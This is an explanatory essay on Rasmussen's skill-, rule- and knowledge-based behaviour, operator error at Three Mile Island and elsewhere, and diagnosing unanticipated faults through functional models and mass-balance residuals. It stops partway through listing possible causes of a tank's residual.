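# Skill-, rule- and knowledge-based behavior and the diagnosis of failures never seen before

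## Three levels of human control: skills, rules and knowledge

The skills, rules and knowledge framework describes how people control complex technical systems such as power stations, chemical plants and aircraft. Jens Rasmussen, an engineer at the Risø research laboratory in Denmark, developed it from the late 1960s onward and gave it its standard form in 1983. Rasmussen distinguished three kinds of operator behavior, and an operator often uses more than one at a time. In skill-based behavior, practiced actions run automatically, as steering does for an experienced driver. In rule-based behavior, the operator recognizes a familiar situation and follows a rule, which may have been learned on the job or read in a procedure. In knowledge-based behavior, neither skill nor rule covers what is happening, so the operator has to reason toward a goal from an understanding of how the system works.

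Knowledge-based behavior takes up little of an ordinary shift, but it matters a great deal when a system fails in a way nobody has seen before, because nobody can have practiced for that failure or written a procedure for it. Researchers have studied this problem longest in nuclear plants and cockpits, but it arises wherever people are responsible for a system that can surprise its designers, which now includes AI systems and the people who oversee them.

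### The accident record at Risø

Reliability research at Risø, Denmark's atomic energy laboratory, began in the 1960s with equipment and instruments, and accident reports helped turn it toward people. In *Ecological Interface Design*, Vicente and Rasmussen (1992) summarized an earlier review of 29 serious nuclear cases and 100 air transport accidents. They stated in strong terms that the errors that caused accidents arose because operators met situations that were unfamiliar to them and that designers had not foreseen, or could not have foreseen.

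*Man-machine communication in the light of accident record* (Rasmussen, 1969) reviews 29 accidents reported in the journal *Nuclear Safety* from 1959 to 1965. Fifteen happened at reactors, nine at chemical plants that treated radioactive or fissile material, and five in hot cells, the shielded rooms where workers handle highly radioactive objects. Rasmussen was less interested in who had started an accident than in why the operator had failed to stop it. Most of the accidents began during non-routine work such as first runs, experiments or maintenance. Only about five began during settled routine, and a technical failure started each of these.

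Human action set off roughly three quarters of the cases. *Outlines of a Hybrid Model of the Process Plant Operator*, a later paper by Rasmussen, gives a similar figure from reviews of major failures, with the human element playing a major role in 70% of cases. These percentages reveal little about what people found difficult. Simple fumbles, such as an accidental movement of a control, had serious consequences in only three of the 29 cases, presumably because designers had expected them and guarded against them. Rasmussen judged that the difficulty lay in working out what state the plant was actually in, since in nearly all the cases the operators could have made the right decision and carried it out if they had known.

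The difficulty differed by type of site. Chemical operators lost track of what each valve, tube and vessel was doing, and the accident followed at once. At reactors, a crew would typically finish a repair or calibration and leave the plant in an unsafe condition, which the console operator later failed to notice. Sometimes this was because the instruments displayed too little, and sometimes because the state they indicated was so unlikely that the operator did not believe them.

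Two findings in the 1969 review fit poorly with the later summary. In about a third of the nuclear cases, somebody had not followed a prescribed procedure. The procedure existed because a designer had foreseen a rare and dangerous condition, but operators could not see the danger on ordinary days, found the procedure clumsy and shortened it. The review also covered "some hundred" air accidents from the digests of the International Civil Aviation Organization. Rasmussen attributed most of them to crews in complex, non-routine situations, typically a landing in bad weather where they had to reconcile the view outside with the instruments, but aircraft designers would have foreseen bad weather.

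The record supports the claim that operators had trouble identifying unusual conditions, only some of which designers had anticipated. This is narrower than the claim usually based on it. Rasmussen warned that the cases were few and that he had sorted them by subjective judgment. Accident records also leave out the occasions when an operator diagnosed an unfamiliar fault and no accident followed.

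Vicente and Rasmussen sort events by how new they are, to operators and then to designers:

- *Familiar events* come up often. Operators have acquired the skills to deal with them through experience and training.
- *Unfamiliar but anticipated events* come up so seldom that operators have little experience of them, but designers have thought about them and built in some help, such as a procedure, a decision aid or an automatic controller.
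- *Unanticipated events* are new to operators, and designers did not foresee them either. No built-in response exists, and the operators have to improvise one.

Careful design cannot eliminate unanticipated events. Designers of a nuclear plant work from a list of accidents that the plant must withstand. The task force that drew lessons from the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear plant in Pennsylvania, pointed out that such a list contains only representative scenarios that someone judged likely or severe enough to consider. Displays have the same limit. If designers choose a set of events and then work out what an operator must see to diagnose each one, they have by definition made no provision for events outside the set. Vicente and Rasmussen call unanticipated events the major cause of life-threatening accidents, but the 1969 review only partly supports this claim.

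### What controls the action

Rasmussen developed his three levels in stages. In the 1969 paper he sketched four ways an operator might work: matching a pattern of readings to a trained response without thinking, recognizing a less usual situation from past experience, following the designer's instructions, or, if those did not cover the situation either, reasoning from a detailed physical understanding of the plant. In *The human data processor as a system component* (1974), he proposed that the mind has two cooperating systems. A conscious processor works one step at a time, with limited speed and capacity, and handles unique conditions that call for improvisation and deduction. A much larger subconscious processor works on many things in parallel and coordinates the body with its surroundings.

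For an epigraph he chose a passage from Xavier de Maistre's *Voyage autour de ma chambre* (1794), whose narrator divides himself into a soul and a beast. The beast can make breakfast alone while the soul wanders. One morning the narrator lays his fire tongs on the embers to toast some bread and lets his mind drift. A burning log rolls onto the hearth, the beast reaches for the tongs, and the narrator burns his fingers. The reach was competent but took no account of the one thing that was different that morning.

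Rasmussen's 1983 framework distinguishes the levels by what controls the action. **Skill-based behavior** is smooth, practiced action that runs without conscious control once the person has formed an intention. Rasmussen's examples are cycling and playing an instrument. The senses are too slow to correct errors during fast movement. Rasmussen cites experiments by R. W. Pew in which people tracked a target that moved back and forth. At slow speeds they corrected errors as they saw them, but somewhere between half a cycle and one cycle per second they switched to producing the whole pattern themselves. Control therefore comes from an internal model of how the body and its surroundings move, and the senses mainly keep that model aligned with the world. Conscious thought enters only as a general adjustment, such as when a driver reminds himself that the road is slippery. The goal lies in the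 intention that started the action. People cannot say afterwards how they did it or what information they relied on.

In **rule-based behavior**, a person carries out a sequence of skilled actions by following a stored rule. They may have learned the rule from experience, a colleague or written instructions, or worked it out on an earlier occasion. When they recognize the situation, they take the next action in the rule. Very often nobody states the goal, because it is implicit in the situation. A rule stays in use because it has worked before, which Rasmussen calls survival of the fittest. It therefore reflects how the system has behaved in the past, and a person can follow it well without knowing why it works. People can report the rules they use, which helps distinguish this level from skill, although the boundary is blurred and shifts with training and attention.

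A person following a rule may reach the goal only after a long sequence of acts, with no direct sign along the way of whether the sequence is succeeding. To notice halfway that the rule is failing, the person has to understand what the system is doing and compare it with what it should be doing. Rasmussen treats this check as a separate activity that runs alongside the rule, one level up.

**Knowledge-based behavior** begins when a person faces a situation for which they have no rule. They form an explicit goal from an analysis of the situation and their overall aims, think of possible plans, and test each against the goal. They may test plans physically, by trial and error, but more often they predict each plan's effects using a mental model of the system's inner structure. The model may represent the system's physical parts, their functions or the purposes of the whole, an ordering that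 Rasmussen called the abstraction hierarchy. Because the reasoning is conscious, people can talk through much of it, and Rasmussen used recordings of people thinking aloud. He doubted that such talk reveals the underlying mental process, but he found it good evidence of which level a person was working at.

The term "knowledge-based behavior" can mislead, because people who follow rules also know a great deal, as do skilled cyclists. In knowledge-based behavior, a person reasons from a model of the system instead of retrieving an answer as a rule-follower does.

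### Signals, signs and symbols

The levels also differ in how a person interprets a reading. Rasmussen distinguishes signals, signs and symbols, and illustrates all three with a flowmeter on a pipe that also has a valve.

An operator who wants a steady flow sets a target on the scale and keeps the needle on it by continuously tracking and reducing any gap between them. The reading is then a **signal**, a quantity in time and space with no meaning beyond its value.

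The same operator also knows some stock responses. With the valve open, one needle position is fine and another means "adjust the flow." With the valve closed, one position is fine and another means "recalibrate the meter." Here the reading is a **sign**, a cue for a known action. Convention or past experience links the two, so the operator can act without thinking about the water.

Now suppose the valve is closed and the operator recalibrates the meter as the rule requires, but the needle is still in the wrong place. The rule provides no next step. If the operator asks what could make a meter register flow in a pipe whose valve is closed, a leak comes to mind. The reading has become a **symbol**, evidence the operator can use to reason about how the parts of the system relate.

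The needle is in the same position in the last two cases. According to Rasmussen, the difference depends mainly on the intentions and expectations of the person looking, and hardly at all on the form of the display. A person can use signs to select or modify a rule, but needs symbols to explain an unfamiliar disturbance, predict what the system will do next, or make a new rule.

Rasmussen retells a story from astronomy that he found in the work of the psychologist Jerome Bruner. In 1795 the French astronomer Lalande was mapping the sky by recording each small region twice, on different nights. In one region a star had shifted between the two observations. Since stars do not do that, Lalande crossed out his first observation, put a question mark beside the second and carried on. The point was Neptune, which other astronomers added to the list of planets half a century later. Lalande took the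 discrepancy as a sign of a faulty observation, for which he had a routine. If he had treated it as a symbol, he could have interpreted it as evidence of a planet. His choice was reasonable, according to the story, because errors of observation are far more common than new planets.

People who use the framework today tend to forget that the same display can be a signal, a sign or a symbol, depending on how someone uses it. In *From Rasmussen to Moylan*, a January 2026 post on the blog Surfing Complexity, a writer who works with software services applies the three terms to dashboards and matches signals to thermometers, signs to traffic lights and symbols to error logs. This makes the terms easier to remember, and error logs do usually take more effort to interpret than traffic lights. But an engineer who has seen the same log message fifty times and restarts the server whenever it appears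 is using it as a sign. A thermometer reading can be any of the three. A nurse who gives a drug above a certain temperature treats the reading as a sign, and a doctor who wonders why a fever has returned after four days treats it as a symbol.

### Common misreadings

A person can act at several levels at once. Rasmussen cautions against reading the levels as alternatives in the caption to his diagram, which stacks them one above another. A driver holds the lane by skill, stops at a red light by rule, and may also be using knowledge to work out a way around a closed road. Vicente and Rasmussen hold that almost any realistic task involves all three levels, and that the levels differ in time frame as well as content, since planning looks further ahead than skill, which deals with the present. Knowledge-based reasoning also produces plans, a plan that works can become a rule, and the rule triggers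 skilled routines.

The levels describe a person's relation to a task, so the same task can be skill-based for one person and knowledge-based for another. A trainee in the first week at a plant may have to reason about a valve adjustment that an experienced colleague makes without thinking about it. Fault diagnosis does not always require knowledge-based reasoning. Vicente and Rasmussen describe Gary Klein's study of over a hundred non-routine decisions by experts in fields such as firefighting, military operations and engineering design. Even in these critical incidents, the experts often recognized the situation from its similarity to earlier ones and acted without comparing options.

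The level a person uses depends on the demands of the task, the person's experience, and the form in which the information arrives. Practice adds experience and so moves work down a level. Rasmussen links his scheme to an older account of skill learning by the psychologist Paul Fitts, in which a learner passes from a cognitive phase, where everything takes thought, through an associative phase to an autonomous one. Working at the lower levels makes experienced operators fast, but it also means that an operator with many uneventful years at the console may have had very little recent practice at reasoning about how the plant works.

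Vicente and Rasmussen write that "no level is globally superior to any other," although the names suggest a progression from habit to understanding. James Reason, the British psychologist who based a well-known model of human error on the framework, found characteristic errors at each level.

### The price of reasoning

Skill- and rule-based behavior is fast, takes little effort, and can handle many things at once, but it works only in familiar situations because the person must already be attuned to their cues. Knowledge-based reasoning can deal with novelty, but it is slow and laborious, proceeds one step at a time, and is more prone to error because working memory is limited. Everything in a plant affects several other things, but a person can attend to only a few elements at once, so the reasoner has to reduce the network of causes to a chain. Rasmussen observed that people therefore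 prefer strategies made of simple steps and, once they have started a line of reasoning, seldom pause to go back or develop a second one in parallel.

Early evidence for this trade-off comes from a small experiment on size constancy, the ability to see a distant object at roughly its true size although its image on the retina shrinks with distance. In *Perception and the Representative Design of Psychological Experiments*, Brunswik (1956), a psychologist at Berkeley, compared two versions of one problem. In both, the correct answer was 8 cm, and a person who matched the image on the retina instead should have answered 16 cm. In one version, 28 undergraduates judged the size by eye in the laboratory, with all the usual cues to distance. In the other, 27 undergraduates, some of them the same people, got the problem as an exam question, with numbers from which they could calculate the exact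 answer. All of them had already learned how size constancy works.

The students who judged by eye gave answers that clustered closely around an average of 8.95 cm, with no particular peak at the correct value of 8 cm. Brunswik expressed such results as a ratio that equals 1 for the true size and 0 for the photographic match, which here was 16 cm. For an average answer R, the ratio is log(16/R) divided by log(16/8), which gives 0.84. The students' judgments were close to the true size but slightly biased toward the photographic match.

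Of the 27 students who calculated, 13 were exactly right. A smaller group answered exactly 16 cm, the correct answer to a different problem. Others were far off, the worst by a factor of about a thousand. The average answer was 14.7 cm, a ratio of only 0.12, and the answers were spread more than ten times as widely as those judged by eye.

Brunswik's explanation fits Rasmussen's levels well. Perception combines many unreliable cues to distance, and because they check one another, no single bad cue can throw the result very far off. Even when Brunswik sampled sizes and distances in everyday surroundings, the worst misjudgments were off by a factor of three or four. A calculation depends on a few exact inputs in a fixed order. Brunswik compared it to trains at a junction, where one wrong switch sends a train to another city even though every track is in good order.

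Later work supports the pattern in part. Brunswik never published a full report of the experiment, so Athy, Friedrich and Delany (2008), in *Replication and Pedagogy in the History of Psychology VI*, had to reconstruct his procedure before repeating it. Reasoning again produced fewer but more extreme errors than perception, although a modern statistical analysis led them to different conclusions from those Brunswik had drawn from his graph. Hammond, Hamm and colleagues (1984) gave expert highway engineers judgments from their own field, presented in ways meant to prompt either intuition or analysis. Intuition was often more accurate, and the rare large errors of analysis did not fully explain the difference. Sundh, Collsiöö and colleagues (2020) turned Brunswik's idea into a statistical model that estimates how often a person carries out a mental procedure with and without error.

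Brunswik doubted that his task was typical, and said one could easily list conditions under which perception goes badly wrong while thinking makes only moderate errors. His two groups also worked under different circumstances, one in a laboratory and the other in an examination, and one group had to judge a distance that was printed on the page for the other. Vicente and Rasmussen use the experiment as evidence about knowledge-based behavior, but the students knew the problem from their course. Many of them may have recalled a method and put in the numbers, which in Rasmussen's terms is rule-based. The cluster at 16 cm looks like a rule-based error, a sound method applied to the wrong question. The experiment is good evidence that explicit, step-by-step work rarely fails but produces large errors when it does. It is weaker evidence about an operator who has no method to recall and must construct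 one while the plant is changing.

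## Why operators keep applying rules after the rules have failed

Reasoning from a model of the system is slow and sometimes goes badly wrong, so people put it off. An operator in an unfamiliar situation also seldom knows at first that it is unfamiliar, and has to discover that the usual rules no longer apply before this reasoning can start.

Operators can notice that a rule does not apply before they act, if something about the situation looks different from when they learned the rule, or afterwards, if the action does not have its usual effect. Either way, they need a definite expectation to compare with the readings, and a rule may not supply one.

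A rule can even lead a person to dismiss evidence that the rule has stopped working. Electricity in the United States alternates at 60 cycles per second. A power-station operator who has only seen readings below 58 when the meter was working badly will reasonably come to treat a low reading as a cue to recalibrate the meter. At one stage of the 1965 U.S. blackout, this habit led to the loss of a generator, because the frequency really had dropped and people had learned to discount low readings.

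### The decision ladder

In the mid-1970s Rasmussen worked out the steps a person would take to handle an event with no shortcuts at all. He called the result the decision ladder, because the person climbs from the raw event to its meaning and then descends to an action. Suppose pressure builds up in a pipe while a worker at a chemical plant is moving liquid from one vessel to another:

1. *Detection.* An alarm or a glance at the panel alerts the worker that something needs attention.
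2. *Observation.* The worker collects readings, such as the pressure, the flow, the valve positions and the temperature outdoors.
3. *Identification.* The worker decides what state of the plant would produce those readings. In this case the liquid has solidified in a cold stretch of pipe.
4. *Evaluation.* The worker considers what this state means for safety, for the equipment and for the batch, and decides which matters most.
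5. *Choice of task.* The worker settles on what to achieve, which is to clear the blockage before the pressure rises any further.
6. *Procedure.* The worker plans the steps, such as stopping the transfer and switching on the electric heating along the pipe.
7. *Execution.* The worker carries them out.

Experienced people rarely go through all seven steps of the ladder. They may recognize the state of the plant at once from a pattern of readings, or know the task as soon as they know the state. A very familiar alarm can take them from detection straight to a procedure. Highly practiced responses go from detection to execution, which is skill-based behavior. Rule-based behavior crosses the ladder somewhere in the middle, and only knowledge-based behavior goes all the way to the top.

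Shortcuts save the most time when they skip identification and evaluation, the hardest steps. But those steps would also give the worker something to check. For example, a worker who concludes that a valve is closed may later find it open and realize the conclusion was wrong. Going straight from the alarm to the usual procedure involves no such conclusion, so the worker has less to check against later readings.

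The ladder is better for showing which routes an operator could take than for determining which one they took. Much of the evidence behind it comes from recordings of people talking through their work, and a listener can't tell whether the operator skipped a step or took it silently.

### Rules first, reasoning last

James Reason's Generic Error-Modelling System, published in *Human Error* (1990), describes how people move between Rasmussen's levels when something goes wrong.

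During routine work, people check now and then that things are going to plan. When a check turns up a problem, they look for a familiar pattern in the information immediately around them. If they find one, they apply the rule that goes with it and see whether the problem disappears. If it does not, they gather more information and try another rule. They turn to reasoning only when they have run out of rules. They first look for an analogy with a familiar problem, because a good analogy would let them go back to using a rule. They analyze how the system works only when that fails too.

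Reason (2008), in *The Nature and Varieties of Human Error*, calls human beings "furious pattern matchers" and describes several biases that keep them matching. People favor responses they have used often and responses that resemble the most noticeable features of the problem. They also avoid effortful thinking even when conditions demand it, which he calls reluctant rationality. He illustrates the bias toward familiar answers with a children's game in which the answers to a string of questions are "oak," "croak," "joke," "cloak" and "smoke." When then asked what the white of an egg is called, most people wrongly say "yolk."

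In Reason's account, a rule's strength depends on how often it has worked, and a person may apply a strong rule even when a weaker one fits the situation better. Reason calls this a **strong-but-wrong** error. The rule is usually a good one, and the person applies it competently in circumstances it does not cover. The error is especially likely at what he calls a first exception, when a person first meets a case where a reliable general rule does not hold. They have no more specific rule for that case, and all their experience supports the general one.

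Reason divides the information an operator has into three kinds. Signs fit the rule, countersigns indicate that it does not apply, and nonsigns have no bearing on it. He gives the example of a family doctor who sees a feverish child during a flu epidemic and misses the child's meningitis. The fever and the epidemic are both signs for the flu rule. Any symptom that flu does not explain is a countersign, but the doctor has to pick it out from everything else the child and parents report, and may explain it away because flu has been the right diagnosis all week.

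In one chemical plant accident, a worker finished pumping a liquid, pressed the stop button and saw the "pump running" light go out. Hours later the pump's high-temperature alarm sounded. The worker assumed the alarm was faulty, since a stopped pump does not overheat, and soon afterwards the pump exploded. A wiring error made during an earlier modification had caused the button to switch off the light but leave the pump running. The alarm was a countersign to the rule that a dark light means a stopped pump, but the worker kept applying the rule.

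Strong habits can intrude at the skill-based level in the same way. In 1982 a bus driver in Wales took a double-decker under a low railway bridge, on a route he normally drove in a single-decker, and six people died. He told the inquest that it was not in his mind that he was driving a double-decker. Reason estimates that about 40% of absent-minded slips are intrusions by a strong habit.

The operators at Three Mile Island used a rule of this kind. In normal running, the water level in the pressurizer, a tank in the reactor's cooling circuit, indicated how much water the whole circuit held. Vicente and Rasmussen point out that the operators did not know the conditions under which this cue was valid. During the accident, the water in the circuit began to boil and formed pockets of steam, after which the level no longer tracked the amount of water. The operators kept reading it as they always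 had and believed there was plenty of water when there was not. One of them, Craig Faust, told Congress that the crew were considering several procedures and still trying to decide which to follow, although nobody had written one for what was happening.

Reason's model fits cases like these well, but it is easy to fit after the fact, because almost any mistake by an experienced person looks like the use of a strong-but-wrong rule once investigators know the right answer. The model also does not specify how many rules have to fail before a person gives up on rules. Experiments can at least establish that past success with a rule causes people to persist with it.

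### Water jars and missing branches

The best-known of these experiments is in the psychologist Abraham Luchins's *Mechanization in Problem Solving* (1942). Luchins asked people to measure out a quantity of water using three jars. In one problem, the jars hold 21, 127 and 3 units, and the target is 100. The solution is to fill the 127-unit jar, then pour off 21 units once and 3 units twice. If the jars are labeled A, B and C, the formula is B − A − 2C, which also solves the next few problems.

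The next problem has jars of 23, 49 and 3 and a target of 20. The recipe still works, since 49 − 23 − 6 = 20, but it is much easier to fill the first jar and pour off 3. A later problem has jars of 28, 76 and 3 and a target of 25. Here the recipe fails, giving 42, while the easy method gives 28 − 3 = 25.

In the figures usually quoted from this work, 83% of the people who had practiced the recipe kept using it on problems that had an easier solution, compared with fewer than 1% of those who had not practiced it. On the problem that the recipe could not solve, 64% of the practiced group failed, as did 5% of the others. Psychologists call this tendency **mental set**. A method that has just worked makes other methods harder to see.

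The 64% matters more for operators than the 83%. Using a long method that works wastes little effort, and a person who has one has no strong reason to look for another. But on the last problem the method plainly gave the wrong amount, and most of the practiced group still failed to find the solution, which was a single subtraction. So noticing that a rule has failed may not be enough, because the habit still narrows what a person looks for. The results carry over only partly to control rooms. Nothing was at stake in the puzzles, and people may have assumed, as students do with a page of exercises, that they were supposed to practice one method. An operator has much stronger reasons to abandon a failing rule, but has also usually practiced it for years instead of minutes.

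A person may also not notice that a rule has failed because the display leaves out the information that would show it. Vicente and Rasmussen describe an experiment by Erik Hollnagel in which people controlled a simulated industrial process. They tended to treat the process as if it were physically laid out the way it appeared on the screen, and to ignore relationships that the screen did not show. The participants were control engineers, so ignorance is an unlikely explanation.

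Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found something similar with fault trees, which are branching diagrams of the ways something can fail. They left out some branches and asked people to estimate how likely each kind of failure was. People largely ignored the missing categories. Telling them explicitly to consider failures that were not on the diagram reduced the effect but did not eliminate it, and technical experts did no better than novices. A crew may therefore not think of a kind of fault that its displays have no place for, even if everyone on shift could explain it.

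### Why recognition usually works

People are usually right to prefer rules. If a faulty sensor causes a particular alarm 99 times in 100, an operator who simply resets the sensor will be right 99 times and have time for other work. Lalande made a similar judgment when he blamed his own observation rather than the star. The policy is good overall, but all its failures occur on the rare occasions when something new has happened.

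The strongest evidence for recognition is Gary Klein's study of over a hundred non-routine decisions, for which he and his colleagues interviewed the experts who had made them. Vicente and Rasmussen found it surprising that the experts had relied on recognition so often, since non-routine incidents would seem to call for analysis. The experts could quickly think of one plausible action, so they did not need to list all the options.

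Klein explains this with the recognition-primed decision model, which he described in a chapter of *Decision Making in Action* (1993). When experts recognize a situation as typical, they know which goals are realistic, which cues to watch, what should happen next and what people normally do. They then imagine carrying out the usual action. If they foresee a problem, they adjust the action, and if they cannot fix the problem, they consider the next action that comes to mind.

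Experts can abandon a wrong rule when events don't match what they expected. Klein's best-known example, from *Sources of Power* (1998), is a fire lieutenant who led his crew into a house with what seemed to be an ordinary kitchen fire. They sprayed water on it, but it did not die down as expected. The living room was also too hot for such a small fire, and the fire was too quiet. The lieutenant could not say what was wrong, but he ordered everyone out, and soon afterwards the floor they had been standing on collapsed. The fire was in the basement, which he had not known existed. He never diagnosed the fire, but he recognized that his rule was failing because he knew in detail how a kitchen fire should behave, and he had a safe action that did not depend on knowing the cause.

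People can also perform almost all of a demanding task by recognition. Kirlik, whom Vicente and Rasmussen also cite, trained people to do a complex control task well, then reproduced their performance with a model that relied almost entirely on perception and action. The model needed deliberate reasoning only in the rare cases when the visible information did not determine what to do.

Klein's cases are hard to apply to an unanticipated event in a plant. The interviews took place afterwards, so they depended on what the experts remembered and could put into words. Even when a fire is non-routine, a commander who has attended hundreds of fires has already seen most of what a fire can do. Above all, firefighters can see, hear and feel the fire. Vicente and Rasmussen note that plant operators usually cannot directly observe what matters for their goals, and depend on whatever the designers chose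 to measure and display.

In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), Klein and Daniel Kahneman, a psychologist known for his work on errors of judgment, concluded that intuition deserves trust only when the surroundings provide regular cues and the person has had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Operators have, by definition, not had that practice with an unanticipated event, and at Three Mile Island the main cue also stopped being regular. Operators' confidence does not warn them of this, because an old cue can feel just as convincing after its meaning has changed.

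### Trained emergencies in an untrained form

Pilots have many rules for emergencies and rehearse them regularly. After several fatal crashes in which crews had not used skills they had learned in training, Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested how well pilots performed the responses they had rehearsed. In a realistic simulator, they gave 18 airline pilots three emergencies that are standard in the periodic tests airline pilots have to pass: an aerodynamic stall (in which the wings lose lift), a sudden change of wind close to the ground, and an engine failure on takeoff.

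Each pilot faced each emergency both as it is practiced in training, where pilots know roughly what is coming and when, and in a less predictable form, closer to how it might happen on a real flight. The pilots responded appropriately and similarly to the familiar form, but their responses to the unexpected form were less appropriate and varied widely.

Because the same pilots faced both forms, differences in ability cannot explain the result. They knew the right response and were equally skilled at carrying it out in both. Training had given them plenty of practice at procedure and execution, the last steps of Rasmussen's ladder, but very little at detection and identification, because they knew from the instructor and the timetable which failure to expect and when. They had mainly rehearsed the action part of each rule rather than recognizing the condition for applying it.

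The study included only eighteen pilots. People in a simulator expect something to go wrong, so the gap may be larger on a quiet night flight. The events were anticipated and a correct rule existed for each, which made them easier than the problem the crew at Three Mile Island faced, but experienced pilots still had trouble with them.

Landman (2018) tested a remedy, again in a simulator. One group of pilots practiced with unpredictable, varied scenarios and another with more predictable ones. The first group coped better with an unexpected situation, while the two groups performed about equally well on control tests. Variety probably helps because pilots practice recognizing problems as well as responding to them, and get a better sense of where each rule stops applying.

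## What a functional model of a system contains

Varied practice helps people notice that a rule no longer applies, but they then have to work out what is happening from what they know of the system. This takes a functional model, a representation of what the parts do for the system's purposes and how they constrain one another. Without one, an operator may know where every valve in a plant is and how to open it, and still be unable to tell whether the plant is losing water.

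Rasmussen's abstraction hierarchy describes what a functional model of a system contains. He first published it in a technical report in 1979, and it grew out of his group's analysis of what operators would need in order to control a plant during an event that nobody had planned for.

### Five descriptions of one plant

Vicente and Rasmussen (1990), in *The Ecology of Human-Machine Systems II*, worked through the hierarchy for DURESS, a simulated plant for use in experiments. Two streams of water, each with a pump and three valves, feed two heated reservoirs. The operator has to keep one reservoir at 40 °C and the other at 20 °C, while each supplies as much water as its users demand. The hierarchy describes this plant five times:

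- *Functional purpose* is what the plant is for. Each reservoir must supply water at its set temperature in the amount demanded, without spilling, boiling or damaging the equipment.
- *Abstract function* is the plant's accounts of mass and energy. Water enters a reservoir, stays there or leaves. Energy arrives with the incoming water and from the heater, stays in the reservoir or leaves with the outgoing water.
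- *Generalized function* is the set of standard engineering jobs that produce those flows, such as supplying, heating, cooling, storing and removing water. An engineer can describe these jobs without mentioning any particular equipment.
- *Physical function* is the equipment that does the jobs, with its settings and connections. In DURESS this means the pumps, valves, heaters and reservoirs. The operator can act on the plant only at this level.
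- *Physical form* is what the equipment looks like and where it stands.

Each level of Rasmussen's hierarchy describes the whole plant in its own vocabulary, whereas an ordinary parts list divides the plant into subsystems and the subsystems into components. The levels are linked as ends and means. From any item, a person can look one level up to see why it is there and one level down to see how the plant achieves it. Heating, for example, is there to maintain the reservoir's energy, and the heater provides it.

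One means often serves several ends. Incoming water adds mass to a reservoir but also cools it, so an operator who lets in more water to raise the level will lower the temperature unless the heater adds more energy. No design could avoid this, because temperature depends on the energy per kilogram of water. Other side effects come from the designers' choices. Either stream in DURESS can feed either reservoir, so an operator who changes a valve for one reservoir may take water from the other. Separate streams would prevent this, but the operator could not then switch a reservoir to the other stream when a pump failed.

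Vicente and Rasmussen found five levels useful for process plants and expected other kinds of system to need different ones. For a neural network, it is much less clear what the middle levels would be.

Vicente and Rasmussen also argued that people reason in this way. Their 1992 paper cited studies that had matched the problem solving of chess masters, computer programmers and nuclear plant operators to levels of the hierarchy. This is modest evidence, since an analyst can place almost any remark about a system at one level or another. Many other studies have found that experts organize their knowledge by function, but Vicente and Rasmussen cautioned that treating this as proof of an abstraction hierarchy in experts' heads would go well beyond the data. The hierarchy is better supported as a description of what there is to know about a plant than as a description of how people think.

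### Reasons and causes

The hierarchy also separates two kinds of explanation, a distinction Rasmussen took from the philosopher Michael Polanyi. One kind gives the reasons for proper function, starting from the system's purpose and working down. For example, a reservoir has a heater because its users need water at 40 °C, which requires a supply of energy, which requires something that heats.

The explanation of a malfunction starts with the physical parts, not the plant's purpose, and works upward. A heater burns out because its element has corroded, so heating stops, the reservoir's energy falls and the water becomes too cold. The effects of a leak also spread upward, disturbing the storage of water and heat, then the reservoir's mass and energy, and finally the supply to the users.

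Diagnosing a fault requires knowing both what a part is for and how it works physically. A physical description alone cannot identify a fault, because the same condition can be a defect in one object and not in another. A hole in the bottom is a fault in a reservoir but not in a colander. Knowing a part's purpose, however, does not explain how metal corrodes or valves stick. Someone diagnosing a plant therefore has to reason downward from its purposes to establish what each part should be doing, and upward from physical processes to find what could have produced the part's current state.

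### Faults as broken constraints

Designers connect the parts of a plant for a purpose, so certain quantities depend on one another while the plant works. Vicente and Rasmussen call these relations constraints. Some come from the plant's purposes, some from the laws of nature, and others from the choice and layout of the equipment. In a power station, the purposes are to produce power and to do so safely, the laws are those of thermodynamics, and the equipment adds relations such as water flowing when a pump is running and its valve is open.

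When the plant is normal, all the relations in its functional model hold. A fault changes the plant's structure or the way it functions, so at least one relation stops holding. To detect the fault, an operator has to detect a broken relation, which requires a value for every variable in it. For example, an operator who knows how much water enters a reservoir and how fast the level is rising, but not how much water leaves, cannot check whether the amounts balance.

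Nobody knows in advance which constraint the next fault will break. Vicente and Rasmussen concluded that operators need all the constraints relevant to the plant's goals and the variables in those constraints, and that a display should show both.

A functional model contains the relations that hold when the plant works normally. These are limited in number, unlike the possible faults, and designers should know them because they built the plant around them. Operators who have the model do not need a list of faults, because a cracked weld, a drain valve left open and a kind of leak nobody has imagined all upset the same mass balance.

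The AI researcher Randall Davis used the same idea in a program that diagnosed digital circuits. The program worked out what values a healthy circuit would produce and looked for mismatches with the actual values. It had no list of known faults, so it could diagnose faults that nobody had described to it.

A leak in a reservoir breaks the assumption that water can leave only through the outlet pipe, but the law of conservation of mass still holds. Any discrepancy in the mass balance therefore means that water has gone somewhere unexpected or that an instrument is wrong. Vicente and Rasmussen argue that such laws of nature give operators a basis for control whatever the abnormality is.

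The argument has limits, some of which Vicente and Rasmussen state themselves. Operators may fail to notice or understand a reading that would reveal a fault, and designers may leave out a relation that turns out to matter. Vicente and Rasmussen imagine a person who ties their shoes with robotic arms, guided only by meters that show the positions of the arms, the laces and the shoe. If a lace broke, its tension would help explain what had happened, but the designer had no reason to measure it. They reply that the plant's original equipment and the laws that govern the plant still limit what an operator can do. This is more convincing for the laws than for the equipment, because a fault can create a path or a connection that was not in the design.

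Some faults also break a relation that is not in use at the time. If a standby pump has seized, its switch no longer controls any flow, but the fault will not show in any reading until somebody tries to start the pump.

Automatic control can hide a fault too. If a controller holds a reservoir's level steady by letting in more water, it will replace whatever leaks out. The level will be right and the users will get their water, so an operator who checks only the goals will find nothing wrong. Comparing inflow with outflow will reveal the leak, because more water is entering than leaving while the level stays the same.

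### A tank that fills too slowly

To measure how far a system departs from its expected behavior, control engineers use a model of normal operation to predict a quantity, then subtract the measured value. The difference is called the residual.

Suppose one heated tank has a meter on its inlet that reads 10 kg/s and a meter on its outlet that reads 8 kg/s. The tank should gain 2 kg of water every second. Its level gauge shows that it is gaining only 0.5 kg/s:

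residual = (10 − 8) − 0.5 = 1.5 kg/s

After ten minutes the tank should have gained 1,200 kg, but it has gained 300 kg, so 900 kg are unaccounted for. An operator who looks only at the level will see it rising, as it should when more water enters than leaves.

Real meters never agree exactly, so the operator also has to judge whether a residual is large enough to indicate a fault. If each flow meter can be wrong by 2%, the two together can produce a residual of up to 0.36 kg/s with no fault. A residual of 1.5 kg/s is far outside that range, but a leak of 0.3 kg/s would not stand out from meter error.

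The residual establishes that something is wrong, but it does not identify the cause. Any of these faults alone would produce it:

- The tank is leaking 1.5 kg/s.
- The inflow meter reads too high, and only 8.5 kg/s is entering.
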